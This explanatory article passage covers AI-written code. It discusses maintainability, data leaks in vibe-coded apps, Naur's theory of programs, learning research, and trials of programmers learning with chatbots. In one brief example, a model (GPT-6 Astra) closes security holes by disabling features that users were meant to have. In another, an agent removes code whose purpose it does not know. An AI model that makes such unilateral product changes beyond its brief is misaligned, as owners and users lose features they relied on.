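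For someone deciding whether to leave code unread, the bigger problem is that the trial didn't test that. It took place in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. One participant with 30 years' experience described constantly having to remind the assistant to follow current practice. The trial is decent evidence that AI-assisted code is no harder to maintain when a professional steers the assistant, but weak evidence about code that nobody looked at.

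The participant who came closest to full delegation let the assistant do most of the work and acted as its mentor. That solution had the highest CodeHealth score in the trial, 9.12, and tests covered 98% of it, but it added 3,094 lines. Four of the AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. Some of the extra length was harmless, since about 90% of the largest submission was comments, tests and a ready-made library, but it still gives the next developer more to read.

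The problems are easier to see over a longer period. Borg and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by He and colleagues, which used data from 806 GitHub projects to estimate the effect of adopting Cursor, an AI code editor. The projects produced much more code, but the code became more complex and set off many more warnings from automated checkers. He and colleagues concluded that the early gains tend to give way to maintenance work. The two studies don't really conflict, because problems have more time to build up in a project that takes in generated code every week than in one handover of one feature in a small program.

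Neither study covers developers who give the second task to an agent too, which many would do now. An agent doesn't get tired of long files, so the extra lines may matter less than they did in 2024. It's unclear whether an agent would work as well on a program that no person has ever understood, and the recipe app was too small to test this.

### Prototypes in real use

The case for leaving a prototype's code unread fails if people come to depend on the prototype, and it is hard to find out how often that happens. The nearest figure comes from Deng and colleagues, who found that 984 of the 8,695 vibe-coded web apps in their sample, about 11%, were running on the public internet. Some of those are presumably demos with no users, but the count also misses apps whose owners keep the code private, as most businesses do. They also removed the smallest projects before counting, which probably raised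 the share.

Companies don't always know which of these apps they have. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify while studying employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several, including one with a shipping company's information about expected vessels. On some of the tools, a new app was public unless its maker changed the setting, so an employee could build something for their own team and, without deciding to release it, put it where Google would list it.

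Other prototypes drift into use because they work. Linkable began as a free demonstration. After Palmer's first report, it came back with a $2 charge and a version of the same hole. Lemkin's app was nine days old and already held records of real people. A vibe-coded prototype may have no manager and no shipping date, so there is no obvious moment to review the code. According to Cornelißen's summary, Crissy Field advises having somebody check access rights before any customer or business data goes into the app, and again after every large change.

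### From a flaw to a loss

Very little of this evidence shows that anyone was hurt. The open databases at Linkable and Moltbook were found by security researchers, who publish what they find, while a thief would keep quiet. *Handelsblatt* thinks criminals could have been exploiting the Lovable apps for at least a year, but that is a warning about what was possible, not a report of a theft. The Palantir engineer's post is the clearest sign that people outside the security field were getting in.

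Exposed data can also be fake. The security researcher Joel Margolis points out that a vibe-coded app may contain only placeholder entries, which makes leaks hard to confirm from outside. Wix, which owns Base44, complained that Red Access had given it no examples to check. Red Access disputed this and, according to PPC Land, said it had contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that the data was exposed. That is a small sample of the roughly 5,000 suspected leaks, and Red Access chose whom to contact.

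The incidents show that unread code can expose thousands of people, but not how likely that is, because vibe-coded apps that work for years don't make the news. Audits start from a known number of apps and count the holes an attacker could use, so they give an owner a rough idea of the chance that the code has a serious hole. To estimate the expected loss, the owner still has to guess how likely somebody is to use the hole and how much the people whose data is in the app would lose.

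## Why writing code might build understanding, and what that understanding is for

Even when a mistake in the code couldn't hurt anyone, a person who doesn't write it may miss a chance to know that program well or to become a better programmer in general. The best-known argument about knowing the program comes from a computer scientist writing in 1985. The evidence about general skill comes mostly from psychologists who studied how people learn word lists and school mathematics.

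### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, not the program text. He called this knowledge a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people have a theory of an activity when they can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Having Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, takes more than knowing that force equals mass times acceleration. A person must also see that this law applies to both pendulums and planets, and recognise new cases where it applies.

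Programmers who have the theory of a program can match each part of the code to what it deals with in the world, and can justify why the code is written that way. They can also see how to fit a change into the existing design. Suppose a clinic's booking program leaves ten minutes free after every third appointment. Anyone who reads the code can find the gap, but a programmer with the theory also knows that the nurse restocks the room then, and therefore what to do when the clinic hires a second nurse.

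A comment in the code could mention the nurse, but Naur argued that no set of documents can answer every such question in advance. To fit a change in well, a programmer has to notice that the new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur thought people couldn't write down rules for noticing that kind of resemblance, just as they can't for recognising a face or a tune.

His evidence was two cases. In one, a group wanted to extend another group's compiler to a slightly larger programming language. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the right to ask the original programmers for advice. Even so, several of their main proposals ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives.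 Other people later took over the extended compiler without the original programmers' help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so much had been added around it that it was no longer useful.

The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who had worked on it since its design found faults using little more than the annotated code and what they already knew. The people who ran individual installations had full documentation and guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that those programmers could clear up easily.

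These cases show only that good documents sometimes fail, whereas Naur claims that they must. Barn and Clark, later critics, object that a program may have several theories. They also argue that people must be able to state a theory separately from the program, because otherwise no one can test it until the program exists, which is too late.

Naur called a program alive while programmers who have its theory control the changes to it, and dead once that team has broken up. A dead program can keep running and giving useful results, but its death becomes apparent when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. He advised a new team to throw the old text away and solve the problem afresh, which would probably cost no more than reviving the old program.

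By these definitions, a vibe-coded program is dead on the day it first runs, unless the model counts as having the theory. Naur would have said it doesn't, because he believed only people could have one. But Ryle's test is about what someone can do, and a coding agent can change a program, give reasons for its parts and answer questions about it. Naur's argument about rules doesn't clearly apply to the agent either, since a language model doesn't work from rules somebody wrote down. A better objection is that the agent doesn't keep the theory. It usually starts a new session by reading the code and some notes, so it has to revive the program from documents each time.

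Agents now do this well enough to suggest that Naur was too strict. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, completed most of what was missing from Willison's vibe-coded pwasm. But pwasm has to match a published specification, so what it deals with was already written down, whereas nobody has published the reason for the nurse's ten minutes. An agent can't recover the facts that explain a program from its code if they exist only in people's heads, so it has to rely on somebody remembering to mention them.

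*Dave's Paper Notes* points out that Naur was writing about the theory of a particular program, not about learning to program. But Naur did think that programmers build better theories when they know model solutions to typical problems. Psychologists have tested whether people gain such general knowledge better by producing solutions or by studying them.

### Producing answers, and getting them wrong

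People remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Andy Matuschak's *Generation effect* describes the 1978 experiment by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf that gave the effect its name. Some people read rhyming pairs such as "wave / cave", while others completed the second word from "wave / c??e". Those who completed the words remembered them better.

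Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, combined 445 results from 86 studies and found that people who generated material scored an average of 0.40 standard deviations higher than people who read it. At that size, the average person who generated the material did better than about 66% of those who read it. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, found a similar advantage, 0.41, for people who had to generate part of a text they were learning from, and extra study time didn't explain it. Researchers haven't settled why the effect occurs. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, used 310 experiments to compare seven explanations.

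Generation is one of what the psychologist Robert Bjork named desirable difficulties, conditions that make practice slower or more awkward but help people remember for longer. Recalling something from memory is another. In an experiment that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later the rereaders recalled more of it, 81% against 75%, but a week later they recalled less, 42% against 56%. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, reviewed the later research on this testing effect and described taking a test as "a potent learning event". A student who chose between the two methods by their immediate results would have picked the one that worked worse a week later. Similarly, building a working program smoothly with an assistant is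 poor evidence of what someone could do alone the next week.

Mistakes can also build understanding. A beginner's program rarely works first time, and each failure shows them that the code doesn't do what they expected. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) says there is ample evidence about when people learn from their own errors. In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur pooled 53 studies that compared attempting problems before a lesson with having the lesson first. Students who made the attempt first, and usually failed, understood the ideas better afterwards, with an effect size of 0.36. Every student got the lesson, though, so the studies don't show that failure is enough by itself. When a coding agent runs the program, reads the error message and repairs the code before reporting back, the person doesn't experience the failure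 or learn whatever it would have taught them.

### Why beginners can learn more from a finished solution

The psychologist John Sweller worried about the opposite danger, that beginners may struggle so much that they learn nothing. His cognitive load theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once, though familiar patterns take up much less room. *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity* (Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2015) uses the equation x + 5 = 8 as an example. A beginner has to keep track of about nine items: the five symbols, how they are related, and the steps that remove the 5 from both sides. Somebody who knows algebra recognises the equation as one item.

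Without a method, a beginner tries moves almost at random. The number of possible orders grows from 6 for three items to more than 3.6 million for ten, so the search quickly uses up the attention the beginner needs for learning. A worked example shows every step of a solution, which removes the search.

In the usual experiment, described in the Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, one group alternates between studying worked examples and solving problems, another only solves problems, and then both take the same test. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average effect size of 0.48 in favor of worked examples. That is about as large as the generation effect, but it favors replacing some problem solving with studying solutions. Examples without mistakes worked better than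 examples with them, so other people's errors may be less instructive than one's own. Surprisingly, worked examples helped less when students were also prompted to explain the steps to themselves.

The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners improve, and it can become a disadvantage. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) collects evidence for this reversal, some of it from work close to programming. The table gives effect sizes from four comparisons, which are positive where people learned more from worked examples and negative where they learned more from the alternative. Relay circuits are the networks of electrical switches that control industrial machines.

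| What people learned | Alternative to worked examples | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs for relay circuits | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Writing equations for relay circuits | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Writing equations for relay circuits | Exploring with an on-screen template | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Using a database program | Exploring with little guidance | 0.91 | −0.31 |

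In the three relay studies, researchers trained the same people and tested them again. The trainees in the second row already knew something about the task, which may be why worked examples didn't help them even at the start. Each study had 17 to 32 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in every row the results shifted in favour of the alternative as people gained experience. Kalyuga's explanation is that people who already know a method waste effort matching a detailed explanation to what they know.

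Chen and colleagues think complexity and experience together account for the conflict between the two sets of findings. In their 2015 geometry experiments, students learned complex material better by studying it and simple material better by generating it. Students who knew more geometry learned both kinds better by generating, presumably because little of the material was still complex for them. *Relations between the worked example and generation effects* (Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2016), a follow-up with immediate and delayed tests, also linked the benefits of studying and generating to the complexity of the material.

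The delay before testing may matter too. In Matuschak's summary of three experiments by Leahy, Hanham and Sweller, students who practised by answering questions did worse on an immediate test than students who restudied examples. On a test a week later they did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to Matuschak's *Worked example effect*, Karpicke disputes the claim that testing stops helping when material is complex. Sweller and his colleagues ran many of the worked-example experiments, so the argument is partly between two schools defending their own findings.

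People can combine studying examples with solving problems. *The contributions of studying examples and solving problems to skill acquisition* (Trafton and Reiser, 1993) found that examples helped most when people used them to solve a new problem. When the examples were separated from the problems, people learned less because they could no longer remember the examples when they needed them.

### What delegation does to a beginner and to an expert

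Delegating code is a form of cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do thinking that one would otherwise have done. How much this reduces learning depends on which thinking the tool takes over. Cognitive load theorists distinguish the effort of understanding a subject from the effort that a bad explanation or an awkward task adds. A beginner who searches for a missing bracket for an hour and then asks an assistant to find it probably misses little learning. If the assistant also decides how to break the problem into steps, the beginner misses the part that would have taught them something. Mayr (2026) warns in *Knowledge Markers* that when AI makes code easy to produce, students may put less effort into reasoning about what a program does.

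A beginner who asks an AI for a game and never opens the code hasn't written any code, corrected any mistakes or studied a solution, so all of these theories imply that they will learn almost no programming.

The theories differ on how much a beginner learns from reading code the model wrote. The evidence on worked examples suggests that a short, clear solution could teach them more than an evening of working without guidance. But 600 lines of generated game code are a poor worked example, because they may contain dozens of unfamiliar things that make sense only together, and that kind of load overwhelms beginners. A ten-line function with an explanation is much closer to what the experiments used. If Trafton and Reiser are right, the beginner should then write a similar function without help. There are also exercises between reading and writing, such as Parsons puzzles, in which learners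 put the scrambled lines of a program in order. *A Review of Worked Examples in Programming Activities* (Muldner and colleagues, 2022) covers these puzzles.

People just past the beginner stage may have the most to lose from letting an agent write their code. They know enough to gain from solving problems, and Kalyuga's table suggests that studying finished solutions is no longer the best use of their time. But they also know enough to direct an agent fairly well, so they can easily stop solving problems just when the practice becomes useful.

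An expert who has written forty login forms would learn almost nothing from writing another. But Kalyuga's experts were people with some training in one narrow kind of task, and by that standard an expert in one area is a beginner in another. Torvalds knew a lot about analog filters and less about Python. If he had wanted to learn Python, the predictions for beginners would have applied to him, with some allowance for what he already knew about programming.

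Experience also doesn't protect anyone from the loss Naur described. Even the most skilled programmer can't tell why the booking program leaves a gap unless somebody explains it. Experts may lose some general skill too, since the testing effect suggests that people keep what they practise recalling. The experiments followed people for only days or weeks, so they can't show how quickly someone with 20 years' experience would forget. They also used words, algebra, geometry and circuits, so the trials in which people learn to program with an AI assistant are a more direct test.

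### What the understanding is for

Some people want to understand code because they enjoy it. For everyone else, the value of understanding code depends on what they can do with it, and AI models are changing how useful it is.

Debugging used to be the most obvious use of this understanding. Naur's factory programmers could find faults because they knew the system, but an agent can now find and fix many faults from a description of the symptoms. A person still has to notice the fault. Suppose an agent tidies the clinic's booking program and removes the unexplained ten-minute gaps. The program still runs, and unless somebody wrote a test for the gaps, every test passes and the clinic discovers the mistake only when the rooms run out of dressings.

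Changing a program raises a similar problem. In Naur's example, a compiler's original programmers didn't write the extension, but they could tell at a glance which proposals for it would spoil the design. Directing an agent largely means making judgments like that. When the agent offers a change that works, somebody has to decide whether it will get in the way of the next one.

The most general version of this argument is about supervision. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a factory leaves its operators with the hardest part of the job, noticing when the machines have gone wrong and taking over. They have less practice at running the plant, so they get worse at it. She added that the first operators to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they built through years of manual work, and the next generation won't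 have those skills. Programming is very similar, since Willison and other veterans learned to judge code by writing it.

Models are also becoming better at finding errors than many of the people who would supervise them. If a test, a proof or a second model can check the answer, a person who knows the programming language well may have little to add, and will have less with each new generation of models. People are still needed to say what the program should do. GPT-6 Astra closed the security holes in Spawn by turning off the insecure features. A person could object to that without reading any code, but had to know that players were supposed to have those features.

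Knowledge of a program's purpose, its main design decisions and the people who depend on it will probably stay valuable longest. It is unclear whether people can acquire good judgment about design without having written a lot of code. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to think they can't. But a person working with agents can build ten versions of a program, and see how each one fails, in the time it once took to build one, and that is also practice. The older experiments can't settle this, because nobody in them could produce a finished program by asking for it.

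### Whether models are the next compiler

Many people answer the supervision argument by comparing AI to compilers. In the 1950s, programmers commonly wrote assembly language, in which each line corresponds to roughly one machine instruction. IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957, and many programmers doubted it could match handwritten code. People who make the comparison expect reading Python to soon seem as unnecessary as reading assembly language does now.

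History partly supports this argument. Most programmers stopped learning assembly language, and it did them little harm. People who build compilers, look for security holes or need the greatest possible speed still use it. If models are like compilers, reading code would become a specialist's job, and most people who make software wouldn't need to do it.

 

A company could freeze a language model and its random choices so that the same request always gave the same code, but that code would be no more likely to be right. Böckeler's objection that language models aren't repeatable therefore matters less than it seems.

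The more important difference is what the person specifies. The definition of Fortran fixes what a program must compute, and the compiler chooses only how the machine will do it. A request in English leaves much more open. "Let customers buy credits" doesn't settle how to match a payment to an account. Karpathy's agent matched them by email address, a decision about the product that no compiler could have made for him. Someone who delegates the code to a model therefore also delegates many decisions they may not know exist.

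When a program fails, programmers can also nearly always assume that the fault is in their own code and not in the compiler's translation, but people who use agents can't yet assume that the fault is in their request. This difference shrinks as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining faults comes from what people forgot to ask for.

Fortran programmers no longer had to manage the machine's memory locations by hand, but they still had to work out the steps that would solve the problem, so they kept getting the practice that the research on generation and problem solving describes. Someone who delegates a whole program to AI hands over the problem-solving too. The growth of programming skill after Fortran's release in 1957 is therefore weak evidence that skill will survive the shift to AI-written code.

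A model is most like a compiler when people can state exactly what they want and a machine can check the result, as with the compression library that Claude rewrote in Lean. Few programs have such a complete specification, and writing one for the clinic would require knowing about the nurse. The analogy is a fair reason to stop memorising syntax, and perhaps in time to stop reading most code, but people still need to know what the program is supposed to do and which decisions it depends on.

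### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Programmers have talked about technical debt since 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared releasing hasty code to taking out a loan. The project gets finished sooner, but every later change takes longer, and that extra time is the interest. Two newer phrases apply the comparison to what people know.

Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's loss of understanding of its own program. This is close to Naur's idea of a dead program, except that the team is still there. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had already used "cognitive debt" in June 2025 for the weaker brain activity they recorded in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. "Comprehension debt" has a narrower meaning, which the software trainer Jason Gorman described in 2025 as the extra time that people will need to understand generated code before they can safely change it. By July 2026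 the term had appeared on the technology site TechRadar, in Bailey's (2026) opinion piece *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding*, about AI speeding up output while eroding developers' understanding.

The comparison with debt works well for knowledge of a particular program, because the owner can put off understanding the code until the program needs to change. They can then read the code or have an agent explain it, which gets easier as agents improve. The owner of a throwaway program may never need to understand it. The comparison works less well for skill. Someone who vibe codes a game in order to learn programming can delete the game and no longer need to understand its code, but they still can't program, and an agent's explanation of that code won't replace the practice.

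## Trials of learning a new programming skill with an AI assistant

The most direct way to test these theories is to teach people some programming with or without an AI assistant, then see what they can do without one. The best-known trial of this kind came out in January 2026 from Anthropic, which sells such assistants. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library new to them, and those with a chatbot scored lower on a quiz straight afterwards. Other trials have found no loss in learning, and differences in design may explain much of the disagreement.

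### An hour with Trio

Trio is a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a website. Programmers start several tasks inside a block of code called a nursery, and the program doesn't leave the nursery until every task has finished. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio because fewer people know it than asyncio, Python's built-in equivalent, and because using it requires learning new concepts as well as knowing Python well. Everyone they recruited had more than a year's experience with Python, used it at least weekly, and had tried AI coding assistants.

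After a warm-up exercise without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run, and the other was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Each task came with starter code and a short explanation of the concepts it needed, and everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half of the participants also had a chatbot beside the editor. It ran GPT-4o, could see their code, and would write a correct solution to either task on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could, but participants also knew a quiz was coming, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial.

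The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. Participants had to find faults in code, work out what code would do, and answer questions about general principles. They didn't have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want syntax errors, which an AI or a web search can quickly correct, to affect the scores. The quiz is therefore a better measure of whether someone could check Trio code than of whether they could write it.

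Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies to get a fair comparison. In the first, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, pasting the instructions into a chatbot and copying back the result. The second pilot, with 107 participants, had stricter warnings, but about 25% still cheated. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record everyone's screen. The recordings showed people scrolling between quiz questions to find answers in each other's code samples, so they split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the tasks from five to two, because people with AI were completing more tasks and so encountering more concepts. In the last pilot, 40% of those without AI ran out of time, often because of Python details unrelated to Trio, so the main trial included hints about those details.

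The same kind of cheating could affect any trial that doesn't watch its participants. If people in the group without AI secretly use it, the two groups become more alike, and a real effect can disappear.

In the main trial, people with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on average, an effect size of 0.738 (Cohen's d). This means the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in a hundred trials (p = 0.01). The estimate is rough, because with 52 people the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. The groups were also slightly uneven by chance. Six people without AI had full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming before the trial, compared with three with AI. The AI group was faster on the warm-up, but adjusting for warm-up time barely changed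 the result.

In return, the chatbot users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

Shen and Tamkin describe the loss as 17%, a figure repeated in news reports, but their own numbers show a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. That agrees with the chart in Anthropic's summary, which has averages of about 50% with AI and 65% without. The text of the same summary gives 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Both gaps are in percentage points; in relative terms, a fall from 65% to 50% is a drop of nearly a quarter. When Shen and Tamkin posted a revised version on 1 February, they listed only two changes, corrected typos in the table comparing the two groups and a corrected link. A gap of about 15 percentage points is the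 safer figure, and the conclusion is the same either way.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive, but they have a plausible explanation. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while they worked, compared with one for people with AI. Many of the extra errors concerned Trio itself. For example, if a programmer leaves out the keyword "await", Python warns that the function never ran. To get rid of the warning, the programmer has to find out what "await" does, which was one of the topics on the quiz. This fits the research on learning from one's own mistakes, but the trial didn't assign anyone to make errors, so it can't show that the errors caused the learning.

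Typing out the chatbot's code by hand didn't seem to help. Nine people pasted the code and nine retyped it, and the two groups had similar quiz scores. We would expect this from the generation effect, because copying an answer isn't the same as producing it.

### Six ways of using the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the participants who had the chatbot by what they asked, how often they asked, and how much time they spent coding. This analysis has received at least as much attention as the study's main result.

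| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
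| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The table covers 24 of the 26 chatbot users, and one of the other two had no screen recording. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, a little above the group without AI. These averages may not show that a chatbot does no harm to people who ask for explanations, although Shen and Tamkin write that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes".

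The trial can't establish that, because it randomly assigned who got the chatbot but people chose these patterns of use themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect as causal and the contrast between the patterns as descriptive. Anthropic's summary also warns that the analysis doesn't show a causal link.

Differences in skill may explain both how people used the assistant and how well they scored. The strongest programmers may have asked only about concepts because they could write the code without help, and they would have scored well with any assistant or none. The weakest may have got stuck and kept pasting in their errors. The group that did this was also the slowest, as one would expect of people who were struggling from the start. If the 12 high scorers were the stronger half of the chatbot users, they should be compared with the stronger half of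 the group without AI, who presumably scored well above that group's average of 65%. In that case, even the people with good habits may have learned less than they would have without AI.

The groups are also very small. The most successful pattern in the table, at 86%, includes only two people. Judging by the reported effect size, individual quiz scores had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points, so the average of two people is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction.

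### Assigning people a way of using AI

*HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking specific questions helps students learn. Forty students learned Vue.js, a toolkit for building web pages, with a chatbot running GPT-5.4-mini. All of them first had a short lesson on asking for the help they needed. Half, chosen at random, also had an add-on that detected vague questions and prompted them to rewrite each one, naming the concept they were stuck on and the kind of help they wanted, such as a hint or a similar example.

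The add-on made students' requests to the AI more specific. On the second task, 65% of first drafts by students with the add-on were specific, compared with 34% for the others. On a six-question test that day, students with the add-on improved by 1.9 points and the others by 1.2, which wasn't a significant difference. A week later, students with the add-on were still 1.9 points above their starting score, while the others were only 0.3 points above theirs.

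This is better evidence than the six patterns that the way people use a chatbot affects what they remember. But the trial was small, and only 30 of the 40 students came back after a week. Jin and colleagues also left out anyone who sent the chatbot fewer than three messages, so their results don't cover students who barely used it. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether students with the add-on learned more than they would have without AI.

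*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an experiment in which some beginners had to explain the AI's code as they built a program. When they later had to repair the program, they failed about half as often as the other AI users.

Even in these trials, the researchers could assign a tool but not a way of thinking. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the same is true of the randomised trials of AI tutoring and feedback. The add-on may have worked by making students think about what they didn't know, or simply because a specific question gets a more useful answer.

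### Experienced programmers in a hurry

Of the 52 participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. Anthropic described the participants as "mostly junior", and reports such as The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* repeated this. Years of coding can include school and hobbies, so some of the 29 may well have held junior jobs. But the participants weren't beginners at programming, and the trial is about how people who can already program pick up a new tool. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show how real novices would do.

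The conditions also gave people little reason to learn. Participants received $150 however they did on the quiz, and they were told to hurry. One person with the chatbot wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy". Another thought the time limit had made them skip their usual effort to understand Trio. A developer who expected to maintain a Trio program for the next year might use the same chatbot differently. But plenty of real programming happens in a hurry, and Shen and Tamkin worry that junior developers under pressure will do what their participants did.

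The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted. The gap might have closed after a week of using Trio at work, or grown as the people who understood less kept delegating more.

The closest thing to a replication, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), did include a later test. It gave 59 computing students, mostly in their first year, 30 minutes to complete three short functions in C. About half could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the rest had Google with its AI features turned off. In the 55 cases analysed, the students with ChatGPT wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69%. They then did worse on ten questions answered without seeing their code, scoring 41% against 53%. Two days later they scored 39% against 52% on the same questions. The effect sizes were 0.71 and 0.77, close to Shen and Tamkin's 0.738,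 and the two groups forgot at about the same rate.

These students were much less experienced than Shen and Tamkin's developers, so the similar result makes it less likely that the loss is limited to Trio or to people with years of practice. But the questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions. For one question, students had to recall a line of code they had submitted. Straight afterwards, 85% of those without AI could do this, compared with 48% of those with it. Part of the gap is therefore in code comprehension, not learning. The students with ChatGPT also spent a third less time on the tasks, 16 minutes compared with 24.

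### Trials that found no loss

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) is an older study that found the opposite. The researchers taught Python to children aged 10 to 17 who had never written programs as text, in ten sessions of about 90 minutes over three weeks. After introducing the children to Scratch, a language in which programs are made by snapping blocks together, they paired them by their scores on a Scratch test and randomly put one of each pair in the AI group. That group could type a description and have OpenAI's Codex insert the code. This Codex was an early code-writing model, not the current coding agent of the same name, and it couldn't hold a conversation or explain what it had written.

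Over seven sessions, the children worked through up to 45 code-writing tasks. Those with Codex scored 80% for correctness, against 44% for those without it, and took a little over half as long. Many of them left much of the work to Codex. When they used it, they submitted its code unchanged about half the time, and a third of their requests were exact copies of the task description.

The researchers then tested everyone without Codex, first the next day and again a week later. On the first test, the groups did about equally well at writing programs (61% for the Codex group, 63% for the other) and modifying them (60% and 59%). A week later, the Codex group scored higher on both writing (59% to 50%) and modifying (48% to 35%), but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures include only the 69 children who finished and exclude the 21 who dropped out.

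The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that Codex did no harm. The next-day result is compatible with a loss of up to about half a standard deviation. The result from a week later is more reassuring, because a true loss of more than about 0.2 standard deviations in writing programs would be surprising. The one sign of harm was that the Codex group made more errors while writing programs in the final test, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues think this may be because the other children skipped more of the tasks.

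Children who had done well on the Scratch test gained most from Codex. A week later, those who had used it scored 86% on writing programs, against 63% for similar children who hadn't. Among children with low Scratch scores, those who had used Codex scored 34% and those who hadn't scored 36%. The researchers suggest that the stronger children already understood ideas such as loops, so a correct piece of Python showed them how to write down something they already knew.

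Two features of the course probably protected the children from the kind of loss that Shen and Tamkin found. After every writing task, each child had to change the finished program by hand, without Codex, before moving on. Instructors also checked every submission and sent back wrong ones with comments. Children without Codex who gave up on a task saw the correct solution before the next exercise, so both groups studied code they hadn't written. The trial therefore compares two fairly well-supported ways of learning, and neither resembles a child learning alone with a chatbot.

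*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory trials with 107 and 69 university students, most of whom had never used Python. Everyone spent exactly 45 minutes on a course of 24 short lessons, each with an exercise, and a randomly chosen half had access to a chatbot running GPT-3.5. The students then answered 20 programming questions alone, earning one euro for each correct answer.

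The students with the chatbot improved slightly more between tests before and after the lessons, by 5.4 questions against 4.8 in the first trial and 5.0 against 4.2 in the second. Neither difference was significant. The laboratory's computers had accidentally blocked copying and pasting in the first trial, so the researchers ran the second with pasting allowed. The share of messages that asked the chatbot for a solution rose from 42% to 64%, and its users got through nearly four more exercises than the students without it, yet they learned no less overall.

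Lehmann and colleagues also found that students who asked the chatbot for solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked for explanations understood the topics better. As with the six patterns, the students chose how to use the chatbot, so this can't show that the type of request caused the difference. But two research teams have now independently found similar results.

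### Why the results differ

The table below gives effect sizes for people's scores without AI. A positive effect means that the people who had used AI did better. The last row comes from a study outside programming, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), in which 211 undergraduates learned about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and wrote an essay, with or without access to AI.

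| What people learned | Assistant | Time | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trio (52 developers) | GPT-4o | As fast as possible, up to 35 minutes | −0.74 | Not tested |
| Functions in C (55 students) | ChatGPT-4.5 | Up to 30 minutes | −0.71 | −0.77 after two days |
| Basic Python (two trials, 176 students) | GPT-3.5 | Exactly 45 minutes | About +0.2 | Not tested |
| Basic Python (69 children, writing tasks) | Codex | Seven sessions | −0.05 | +0.28 after a week |
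| Technical topics (211 students) | Mainly GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | +0.28 | +0.21 after a week |

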